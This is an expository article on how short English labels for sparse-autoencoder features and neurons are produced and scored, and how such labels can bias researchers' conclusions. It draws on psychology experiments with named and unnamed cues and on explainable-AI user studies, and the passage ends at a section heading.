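# How Natural-Language Feature Labels Shape and Bias Human Conclusions in Interpretability

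## What a feature label is and how it is made

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output, look for recurring patterns in them, and try to work out what each pattern contributes. A large language model contains too many patterns for anyone to keep track of as numbers, so researchers give them short descriptions in ordinary words, called labels, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". People use these labels to search for patterns, annotate diagrams, and reason about what a model represents and does. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how well the labels fit the patterns and how people use them.

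### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for every token at each layer. A neuron is one unit in this computation, and its output is a single number called its activation. A neuron is easy to interpret if, for example, its activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero on everything else. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason researchers have moved towards other units. The survey also defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, and notes that a network may hold concepts for which people have no word. A short English label will fit such a concept badly at best.

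One common replacement for the neuron is the feature, which comes out of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually more of them than there are numbers in an activation, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a simple version. An activation x goes in, and the SAE computes a coefficient for each direction, c = ReLU(Mx + b). The rows of M are the directions f₁, f₂ and so on, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, and training minimises

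‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The term with α penalises large coefficients, and in practice it drives most of them to zero.

As a toy example, suppose an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has five directions. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, an activation has 512 or 1,024 numbers. On some token, the toy activation is x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0).

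| Direction | Match with x (dot product) | Offset | Coefficient after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| f₂ = (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 | −1.7 | 0 |
| f₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| f₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| f₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.76 | −1.8 | 0 |

The SAE has rewritten x as 2f₄ + 1f₃, since (1.2, 1.6, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). On this token, feature 4 therefore has activation 2, feature 3 has activation 1, and all other features have activation 0. The sum 1.2f₁ + 1.6f₂ + 1.0f₃ is just as exact, but its coefficients add up to 3.8 rather than 3, so training favours the shorter sum. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time.

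So far, feature 4 is just a direction and a row number. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In most SAE work, and in what follows, a feature is any direction in the dictionary, whether or not it stands for a concept. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that jointly contribute to some behaviour. Researchers draw circuits as graphs, and the text on each node is normally a label.

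### From activations to a label

Researchers used to write labels by hand, after reading passages on which a neuron was active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2 and to test those labels. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". OpenAI also noted that the method describes the text on which a neuron activates but not what the neuron does next. For example, "full stops" would be a fair label for a neuron that activates on full stops, whether it prepares the model for a capital letter or counts sentences.

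Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, rebuilt this procedure for SAE features and made it efficient enough to run on millions of them. They first ran about 10 million tokens of general text through the model, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded where each feature activated. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9b model, 30% activated no more than 200 times and 15% never activated. When the stretches of text were as long as those used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated. Whether a feature gets a label therefore depends partly on the text run through the model.

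For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature activates, and lists how strongly it activates on each. The older practice is to pick top-activating examples, the passages with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made only from these passages tend to be concise and specific but fail to cover the feature's weaker activations. Labels made from passages drawn evenly from the whole activation range can be too broad to be informative.

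A language model, called the explainer, reads the passages and writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 70b. One of their features activates in passages such as "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer's label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and mentions return and reversal only afterwards, though a human reader would probably have put them first. Other labels range from specific ("A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue") to nearly uninformative, such as one that covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. The explainer writes a label for every feature it is given, including those with no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues expect low scores at the next stage to reveal such features.

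A scorer carries out that stage. It is either another language model or the same one with a different prompt. It receives the label and some test passages, and has to predict something about the activations, which it isn't given. Three versions of this task are common.

In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is about 0.97. If the scorer had put its 10 on the fourth token, the correlation would have been about −0.32. The test passages are usually a mix of top-activating and random ones. Cunningham and colleagues give simulation scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries, where the features are in no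 special order. The scores vary widely and include 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object".

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature, but does not have to predict where in the passage the activation falls. Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier because an SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all. Because the test includes passages that don't activate the feature, the score depends on both label precision (the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the feature) and label recall (the share of inputs activating the feature that the label covers).

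In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and has to pick out the passages where the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature activated. A label that names the right word but the wrong circumstances can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

Cost was a major reason for the move away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70b would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 when the scorer works token by token. Writing the labels costs far less, about $200 for a million. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, where earlier methods would have needed about $200,000. At these prices, labeling every feature is easier than choosing which ones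 to label.

The basic procedure is still in use. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* uses detection and fuzzing, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as explainer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scorer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an AI agent propose several hypotheses about a feature, rank them and refine them. *VASAE* (2026) instead drops the separate labelling step and ties each feature to a token from the model's vocabulary during SAE training.

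### Where people meet labels

Readers find most finished labels through a directory. The largest open one seems to be Neuronpedia (2026), a site created by Johnny Lin, where visitors can now search more than 50 million features and other directions from models by Google, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and others. They can search by the meaning of the label text, or enter a passage to see which features activate on it. Each feature's page shows its label, its top-activating examples, how often it activates, and its top logits, which are the next tokens the feature makes most likely.

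The label is meant to save people from reading the rest of that page. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, writes that with labels, "we can quickly understand a latent without having to read its top activations" ("latent" is another word for feature). Lin adds that automatic labels often fail. The same post introduces a new labelling method and shows several features whose new labels are quite different from their old ones. The older method described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, and the new one calls it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" after the new method detected that the token following the strongest activation was always an 8. A third feature's label went from a 23-word description to the single word "sounds".

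Lin considers the new labels better, and for "say 8" the case is strong. But in the "cities" example, the older label summarises the text on which the feature activates, while the new one summarises the tokens that the feature promotes. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* (2025), the settings page for the new method, the explainer is given 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the top ten logits. A label may therefore rest on either kind of evidence, and a single word seldom shows which. The labels are short partly because screen space is limited. They appear by default when a user hovers over a node in an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to a particular next token. Users had generated almost 5,000 of these graphs by June 2025. In a graph with dozens of nodes, users may well read only the hover text.

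### McDermott's warning about names

Concern about such names long predates SAEs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which attacked the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they have. McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be shown, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He proposes calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether one can still convince anybody that it carries out some part of understanding.

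Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples. AI programs of the period often stored knowledge as a web of named nodes, and a programmer might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott says "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky then replaces every name, so that nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. The program still runs exactly as before, because the reader had supplied the meaning of the names.

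Unlike "UNDERSTAND", which McDermott's programmer chose in advance, a feature label has some evidence behind it, because an explainer writes it after seeing passages that activated the feature. Features also begin with the kind of name that McDermott wanted. Cunningham and colleagues number theirs 1-0000, 1-0001 and so on, and labelling adds the suggestive English. The renaming test is still useful for checking what people later conclude. If an argument about a model relies on a feature labelled "deception", one can put the number back and see whether the recorded activations and experiments still support the argument.

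*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports something close to this in a series of "blind case studies" of transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes. The researchers tried to work out what a feature responds to without first reading the passages that activate it, then compared their guess with those passages. In one group of four trials, they counted two successes, one near-success and one failure. In the failed trial, they took a feature to be about biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that researchers can sometimes recover a meaning from a feature's workings alone, which would be impossible with the web of renamed nodes.

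Mitchell also claims that such shorthand can shape how experts think about their systems without their noticing. The evidence is a set of quotations, including IBM on what its Watson program "understands" and a DeepMind researcher on what the Go program AlphaGo "thought" during a match. These show that experts talk this way, but not whether the talk changed anyone's judgment. Within interpretability, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already warned that methods that build intuition from individual examples risked "illusory progress and misleading conclusions", and in some cases had produced them.

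### Two links and two kinds of error

McDermott's complaint conflates two problems that can occur separately. A label may not fit the unit, or it may fit well enough and a reader may still conclude something it does not support.

Applying a label to a unit involves more than one claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs the label describes from the claim that the neuron causally mediates the concept, so that changing its activation changes how the model handles that concept. Either claim can be true when the other is false. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels matched neither their activations nor their effect under steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations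 and observes the output.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) suggests that the readability of features "might bias us toward assuming they implement rather than recognize these concepts". For example, a feature that activates on arithmetic need not do any arithmetic. The paper does not test this conjecture on readers. *VASAE* shows that even a harmless label can be read in several ways. A feature with a location-related name might carry information about place names, street names, spatial prepositions or descriptions of where something is. The paper treats naming as "a preliminary indexing tool" and advises researchers to state which question they are using a feature to answer, and on what evidence.

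Errors in writing a label or in interpreting it can lead people to see structure that is not there. A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may name a clear concept that does not fit the weaker activations. A reader may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate label, for example by inferring that the model is lying when a feature labeled "deception" activates on a story about liars.

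People can also miss structure that is there. The label "citation numbers" hid a feature with a simple and exact job. Someone might also search millions of labels for "deception", find a handful, and decide that the model has no other deception features, even though the results depend on the labels' wording as much as on the model. Such errors are probably harder to catch, because people have a reason to recheck a surprising label but not a dull one.

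Most of the available evidence concerns the link between a unit and its label. This evidence includes tests of labels on new text, steering and other interventions, interpretability illusions (cases where a unit seems to have a simple meaning that further tests do not support), and comparisons with null models, which have no learned structure, such as a network with random weights. If labels for a random network score as well as labels for a trained one, the score cannot be evidence of anything learned in training.

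A study can involve people without testing how labels affect their beliefs. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues study crowdsourced evaluation, in which paid raters judge whether a description fits a unit, usually from the highest-activating inputs alone. These judgments measure the label's accuracy. To learn how a label affects its reader, an experimenter has to keep the underlying data the same, change or remove the words, and compare what people conclude. Psychologists have run such experiments with cues, pieces of information from which a person predicts an outcome, and some studies of people who read explanations of AI models come close. Published conclusions that rested on labels depend on both the label's accuracy and how people interpreted it. When such a conclusion turns out to be wrong, someone has to go back to the unit to find out whether the label was bad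 or people read too much into a good one.

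## Psychology experiments on named and unnamed cues

People judge differently when experimenters change only the names of the cues in a judgment task. Names usually help when they fit the numbers, but names that conflict with the numbers can make people less accurate, even when they can see the correct numbers.

### Predicting an outcome from several cues

In multiple-cue probability learning, a person predicts an outcome from several imperfect cues. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this kind of learning, with abstracts for most. In an experiment by Todd and Hammond (1965), 72 students looked at cards showing a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge. They estimated a number on the back of each card from the size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer. In a typical experiment, participants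 see the correct answer after each guess and complete dozens or hundreds of trials. Experimenters usually add random noise to those answers to imitate the uncertainty that experts face, as Rolison (2009) explains in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*. They then test what participants have learned with a final set of trials without answers.

When a quantity is shown as an unlabeled circle or pointer, people have little reason to expect one answer over another. If the experimenter calls the same quantity "monthly debt" and asks for a credit score, people have an opinion about whether it should raise or lower the score before they see any cases.

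To analyse the guesses, researchers use the lens model, a diagram devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond, Brunswik's student, with introducing its equation to the study of judgment. The cues stand in the middle. Lines on one side show how well each cue predicts the outcome, and lines on the other show how much weight the person gives it. In the short form that Rolison uses, the equation is

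achievement = reliability × task predictability × task knowledge.

Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgments and the true outcomes. Task predictability is the highest correlation with those outcomes that any weighted sum of the cues could reach. Task knowledge is the correlation between predictions made with the best weights and predictions made with the person's own weights. Reliability, which other researchers call consistency or cognitive control, measures how closely the person sticks to one set of weights from case to case. The full equation also has a term for patterns that a weighted sum misses.

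Suppose a doctor works from symptoms with a task predictability of 0.8. If the doctor has nearly the right weights (task knowledge 0.95) but applies them unevenly (reliability 0.7), achievement is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.53. Another doctor could reach about the same achievement with perfect reliability and task knowledge of 0.67. Names could help people by teaching them the right weights or by making them apply the weights they already have more consistently.

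### Miller's experiment

P. M. Miller's "Do labels mislead?" (1971) is the most direct test of what happens when names and numbers conflict. Miller asked 444 judges to predict the examination results of 90 students. The judges were 49 clinicians, 49 statisticians, 124 first-year university students with moderate attainment in mathematics, and 222 other first-year students. They were given each student's scores on a mid-term test (which correlated +0.48 with the examination result), an essay written during the year (−0.32), and a test of coolness in examinations (+0.18).

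Miller told all the judges these three correlations, so they didn't have to discover the weights by trial and error and, in principle, didn't need the cues' names. In one of the nine conditions, the judges also learned what the cues really were. In the other eight, Miller either left the cues unlabelled or gave them false labels.

According to the abstract that Holzworth reprints, people were less accurate when the labels logically conflicted with the correlations than when they matched them well. The difference was significant at the 0.001 level and also appeared in two components of accuracy. The statisticians did not show this difference. They were the most accurate group overall, followed by the clinicians, the more mathematical students and the other students. If Miller divided the 49 statisticians evenly, each condition had only five or six, so the study could have missed a small effect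 on them.

A conflicting label can still be accurate. The cue that correlated −0.32 with the result really was an essay mark, and most people would expect students who write better essays to do better in examinations. To use the cue properly, even a judge who knew exactly what it was would have had to predict lower results for students with higher essay marks.

The harm has two plausible explanations. People may have understood the correlations but relied on the names anyway, or they may have relied on the names because they didn't know what to do with a figure like −0.32. The second explanation fits better with the statisticians' immunity and with an experiment by Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) with 150 people, in which statistically naive participants could not use information about correlations to improve their predictions.

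There is some evidence for the first explanation too. *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference* (Evans, Handley and colleagues, 2002) reports five experiments in which people had to combine a base rate (how common something is in general) with evidence about a particular case. Each came either from the participants' own beliefs or from a statistic on the page. Both sources affected the answers, but beliefs tended to dominate, and participants gave the statistics too little weight.

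Miller's result is more surprising given the wider literature on feedback. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled lens-model results from 259 task environments in 78 papers and found that the most effective feedback in learning studies was information about the task itself. Miller's judges had that kind of information from the start, but the wrong names still made them less accurate.

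### What a wrong sign costs

Miller's three correlations are enough to work out how much a name could cost in the worst case. Assume, for simplicity, that the cues are uncorrelated with one another and that all the scores are on the same scale. The best weights are those that maximise the correlation between the weighted sum and the outcome, which is what *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* calls a proper linear model. With uncorrelated cues, these weights are simply the correlations: 0.48, −0.32 and 0.18. Predictions made with them correlate with the examination result at

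√(0.48² + 0.32² + 0.18²) = √0.365 ≈ 0.60.

Now suppose a judge sees the word "essay", assumes that a good essay is a good sign, and counts the second cue as +0.32. The predictions vary as much as before, but the second cue now pulls them the wrong way:

(0.48² − 0.32² + 0.18²) / √0.365 = 0.160 / 0.604 ≈ 0.27.

The same arithmetic gives the results of some other ways to use the cues.

| How the judge uses the cues | Correlation with the result |
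|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, correct signs | 0.57 |
| Best weights, but ignoring the second cue | 0.51 |
| First cue only | 0.48 |
| Best weights, but with the second cue reversed | 0.27 |

Getting the sizes of the weights wrong hardly affects accuracy here, and neglecting the second cue lowers it by 0.09. Reversing that cue's sign lowers accuracy by 0.34, making the judge much less accurate than someone who uses only the mid-term test. In the lens equation, the judge with the reversed sign has task knowledge of only 0.44 but perfect reliability, so the pattern of judgments would not look careless.

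These figures are calculated, not measured by Miller. Real test and essay marks are probably correlated, and someone who has just read the figure −0.32 is more likely to shrink the weight than to reverse it. But if the arithmetic is any guide, a misleading name on a useful cue can do more harm than a dull name that leads people to ignore the cue.

### When names help

Most of the later experiments found that names helped. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) had 160 students predict either a loan applicant's "credit score" from "average monthly debt" and "average number of creditors", or a "criterion" from "Cue 1" and "Cue 2". The cues predicted the outcome moderately well in one experiment (a multiple correlation of 0.52) and closely in another (0.92). The students with named cues did better on every measure except consistency in the more predictable task.

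Names were especially useful for negative relations, where a higher cue means a lower outcome. The students predicted better from unnamed cues when the relations were positive, but did about equally well either way when the cues were named. Negative relations are hard to learn from numbers alone. Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Dual-processes in learning and judgment*, found that automatic processes help people learn positive cues. Rolison's thesis, which includes eight experiments, found clear evidence of deliberate, explicit thinking only for negative ones. When a cue is named "debt", people can infer that the relation is negative without having to work it out from the numbers.

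In two of the seven experiments in Muchinsky's 1973 dissertation, people did better with positive relations, even though having more creditors would normally be expected to lower a credit score. Apparently, people can keep expecting a positive relation even when a cue's name suggests a negative one.

Muchinsky and Dudycha (1974) gave 200 students a harder problem. One cue was a suppressor, which is useful mainly because it cancels out irrelevant variation in another cue. The students exploited it only when the cues had meaningful names and the outcome was less predictable. When the named relations made no sense, they struggled to develop a consistent strategy.

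It is less clear what the names improve. Koele (1980) gave 60 university students a task with non-linear relations, in which the outcome might, for example, rise with a cue and then fall. Meaningful names made the students' judgments more consistent but did not increase the task knowledge shown in their predictions. Yet when Koele questioned the students afterwards, those who had worked with named cues knew more about the task. Koele suggested that either they had the knowledge but could not apply it, or the questions brought out latent knowledge. The size of the task-knowledge score is also hard to interpret because, as Castellan (1992) pointed out, its values often bunch towards the high end.

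If Koele's result holds more widely, naming a cue mainly makes people's judgments more consistent. This raises accuracy as long as the weights they give the cues are roughly right, but it doesn't correct wrong weights.

Names can also take the place of instruction. Adelman (1981) compared two kinds of feedback in 60 undergraduates: the correct answer after each trial, and cognitive feedback, which describes the relations in the task and in the person's own judgments. Cognitive feedback led to higher achievement when the content of the task gave no hint about those relations, but people who saw only the correct answers did just as well when the content suggested the right ones. Hendrix and Dudycha found that people with sensibly labelled cues could perform very well with no feedback or instruction at all. These people must have already had the relation in mind, and their success depended on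 the experimenters having built a task that agreed with common sense.

### When names fit badly

Sniezek (1986) separated the benefit of having any name from the benefit of a fitting one. In the first experiment, 60 undergraduates predicted an outcome from two cues, and the names suggested which cue mattered more. In the second, 89 undergraduates used a single cue, and the names suggested whether the outcome rose or fell with it. The suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and other participants had abstract labels. The second experiment also included neutral names, which were meaningful but implied no relation between the cue and the outcome.

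People showed the best task knowledge with fitting names in both experiments. More surprisingly, misfitting names sometimes worked better than abstract ones. They made people more consistent in the two-cue task, and both misfitting and neutral names increased task knowledge in the one-cue task.

This result need not contradict Miller's, because the comparisons differ. Miller's main finding compares conflicting labels with well-matched ones, and Sniezek's participants also did worse with misfitting names than with fitting ones. They learned the relation over many trials, so they had a chance to discover that a name was wrong. Sniezek proposed that names make past cases easier to remember, narrow down the rules that people try, and can be reinterpreted when they conflict with the data. For example, someone who finds that longer hours of study go with lower marks may decide that weaker students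 need to study longer. That person keeps the name and now predicts correctly. A researcher could reinterpret a feature label in the same way, and so keep a label that should be dropped.

Evans, Clibbens and Harris (2005), in *Prior belief and polarity in multicue learning*, studied beliefs that people already held. Participants used personality-test profiles to predict how well candidates would perform in certain occupations. Only some of the tests were relevant, participants were not told which, and a quarter of the feedback was random. In a separate study, the researchers had measured which traits people associate with which jobs.

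In the first experiment, these stereotypes had no detectable effect on how people treated the irrelevant tests. In the second, people learned to use the relevant tests better when the true relation matched the stereotype than when the two conflicted. Prior belief therefore made people miss real relations, but did not lead them to see relations in irrelevant tests.

Camerer's 1981 dissertation found more evidence of the second kind of error. Camerer studied crossover interactions, in which one cue changes from a good sign to a bad one depending on the value of another. Labels were crucial in helping people learn these interactions. But when Camerer made the outcomes depend on the participants' own judgments instead of the cues, participants became overconfident and relied on many cues and interactions they had inferred from the labels and from chance variation in the sample.

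People can find patterns in noise without being prompted by names. Alm and Brehmer (1982) asked 48 undergraduates for their hypotheses about a single cue. The students behaved in roughly the same way, and tried the same few rules, whether the task was random or the cue correlated 0.40 with the outcome. In an earlier report, Alm and Brehmer described many people as unable to learn that a random task was random. So a label may not be the only reason, or even the main reason, that someone sees a pattern in a meaningless feature.

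### Names that carry no meaning

A name may help just by being a word. Fotiadis and Protopapas tested this in 2014, in work included in Fotiadis (2017), *Assessing the interplay between language and category learning*. Their cues were artificial sounds that are hard to name. For three days, one group learned to match the sounds with pronounceable but meaningless pseudowords, another matched them with hard-to-name symbols, and a third matched the intensity of the sounds with colours. A fourth group had no training. On the fourth day, everyone did 200 trials of a version of the weather prediction task, in which people learn to predict the weather from cues only loosely related to it.

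The pseudoword group predicted more accurately than the symbol group. Both groups had learned to tell the sounds apart and attach something to each, so the researchers concluded that the words themselves had helped, probably by making it easier to form and test verbal rules. Familiarity with the sounds and the ability to tell them apart each helped as well.

The effect did not appear in a later experiment with hard-to-name shapes. Fotiadis again trained people to attach pseudowords or symbols to the shapes, this time for two days, and then gave them a task with a fixed verbal rule. The groups did equally well, so the benefit of a meaningless name seems to depend on the task. Where it occurs, the benefit is relevant to McDermott's proposal to call a program's main loop "G0034", because a pronounceable nonsense word might keep the practical advantage of a name without biasing the reader. However,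 these experiments did not involve reasoning about programs.

### From exam cues to feature labels

None of these participants was studying a neural network, and most were undergraduates working with two or three cues. The experiments show how names can affect judgment, but not how large the effect is among interpretability researchers. Experiments with people who read explanations of AI models give more direct evidence on that question.

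Miller's main lesson, that readers don't necessarily use the correct numbers they are given, probably carries over to feature labels. A feature's page on Neuronpedia shows the label next to activation statistics and example passages, much as Miller put names next to correlations. Miller chose false labels on purpose, though, while feature labels have some evidence behind them, so most should fit better than Miller's worst ones. They can still mislead a reader in the way that "essay" could. Suppose a feature labeled "claims of honesty" activates mostly when a character in a story is about to lie. A researcher who takes it as a sign of honest text would get the relationship backwards, even though the label is accurate.

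Koele's and Sniezek's results are also a reason to be cautious about consistent interpretations. If names make people more consistent even when they add no knowledge, a researcher may interpret twenty features labelled "deception" the same way and mistake that consistency for evidence that the interpretation is correct.

**Expertise.** The results for Miller's statisticians may not apply to interpretability researchers, even though most of them are also comfortable with correlations. The statisticians could solve their problem with a formula and were given every number they needed. Someone deciding whether a feature means that a model is planning to mislead its user has no such numbers. Training does seem to help with statistical difficulties. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) found that students with more mathematics learned negative relations faster, and that thorough instruction greatly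 improved achievement. But when Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a rule that would have made 70% of their choices correct, those who knew the subject well, or thought they did, used the rule less and did worse.

**Access to the raw examples.** Unlike Miller's judges, who could not read the essays, a researcher can read the passages behind a label. This is probably the most important safeguard that the experiments lacked, but how much it helps depends on which passages the researcher reads. In two experiments for a 1987 dissertation, Kamouri let some participants look up past cases by choosing values of the outcome, let others choose values of the cues, and showed a third group cases in a fixed order. The group that chose by outcome made the least accurate predictions, and the group that saw cases in a fixed order made the most accurate. Top-activating examples are also selected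 by outcome. The parallel is loose, because Kamouri's participants could ask for cases with low outcomes, which a page of top examples leaves out.

Researchers can also run their own experiments, and Klayman (1988) gives some reason to think this helps. In two studies, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended partly on cues nobody had pointed out to them. They were better at discovering these cues when they could design their own trials. Someone who only searches existing labels has no comparable way to find what the labels leave out.

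In most cue experiments, participants see the correct answer after every guess, so a person with a misleading name in mind has many chances to notice. Researchers who read feature labels are seldom told whether their interpretation of each feature was right. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) found that when feedback stopped in a single-cue task, the judgments of 96 high-school students followed the cue more closely than before and responded more steeply to changes in it. Without correction, people may rely more on whatever rule they already have.

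More feedback would not necessarily solve the problem, since Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) found that showing people the answer after every trial made them worse at a task whose properties they already knew. Researchers also cannot easily check themselves by introspection. Rolison notes that experts who judge accurately often have poor insight into how they do it, so a researcher who sincerely reports ignoring the labels may still be using them.

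## Experiments with people who read explanations of AI models

Unlike the cue experiments, studies in explainable AI involve people who are trying to understand a machine. Researchers measure how an explanation changes what these people believe about a model. Most of the explanations are coloured highlights on a single image or passage that show what mattered for one prediction. A feature label is a few words meant to hold for every input, so these results apply to labels only by analogy. The studies are useful mainly for their controls, which show how much of people's success or trust comes from something other than the explanation.

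### Trust in explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies with 50 people each on four ways of explaining an image classifier. Two colour the regions of a photo that counted towards the prediction, and two match parts of the photo to similar parts of training photos. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that participants could not use what they already knew about birds, for example.

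With GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions on bird photos and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Across all four methods and two sets of photos, they accepted between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But every participant saw an explanation, so it is unclear how many wrong predictions they would have accepted without one. Some may have accepted wrong predictions because they assume that an AI is usually right.

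In a harder task, people saw four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With GradCAM on bird photos, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

*HIVE* includes one comparison that comes close to testing the effect of a label. For everyday photos, some participants did this task with the name of the photo's true class on the screen, and others did it without the name. When the model was right, accuracy was lower with the name, falling from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet, another heatmap method. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that the names may have drawn people towards heatmaps that closely fitted the named object. But the spread of individual scores implies a standard error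 of about 5.6 points for each difference, so both drops could easily be due to chance.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 participants judged whether an AI had answered eight questions about short texts correctly. Half of its answers were wrong. Some groups saw highlights in the text, others saw written explanations, and two saw neither. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the two without explanations scored higher than the groups with ChatGPT's explanations, with human highlights, or with one of the two kinds of machine highlights. Participants who saw the other kind of machine highlights scored highest, although people rated those highlights the least helpful.

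Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to judge its answers less accurately. The design partly explains this result, because half the answers were wrong, which gave distrustful participants an advantage. With only about 15 people in each group, the study cannot show that explanations do harm, but it does show that asking people how helpful they find explanations is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy.

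### When readers already expect the answer

People can seem to learn from an explanation when they are relying on what they already believed. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. The 123 participants had to predict the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. One model usually answered correctly. The researchers had trained another to choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs.

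Some participants saw the ten most important tokens highlighted, according to one of two methods, gradients or integrated gradients. Everyone saw the model's actual answer after each guess. The table gives the share of correct predictions, excluding each person's first 15 trials.

| What participants saw | Model that usually answers correctly | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.45 | 0.16 |
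| Gradients | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Without highlights, people given the odd model gave the true answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Both kinds of highlights helped a lot. A researcher who tested only the sensible model would have preferred integrated gradients, but the other kind of highlights worked better with the odd model.

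In a second experiment, 48 people looked at highlights from two models and tried to choose the one that would perform better. When the choice was between a good model and the odd one, they succeeded 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, a difference that was not significant. When a mediocre model replaced the odd one, they succeeded 52% of the time with integrated gradients and 85% with gradients. González and colleagues note that experts might benefit more from integrated gradients than these crowd workers did.

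A study of feature labels would need the same kind of control. If every feature in it behaved as an English speaker would guess, participants could predict activations from common sense, and researchers would mistakenly attribute their accuracy to the labels.

### How much the content of an explanation adds

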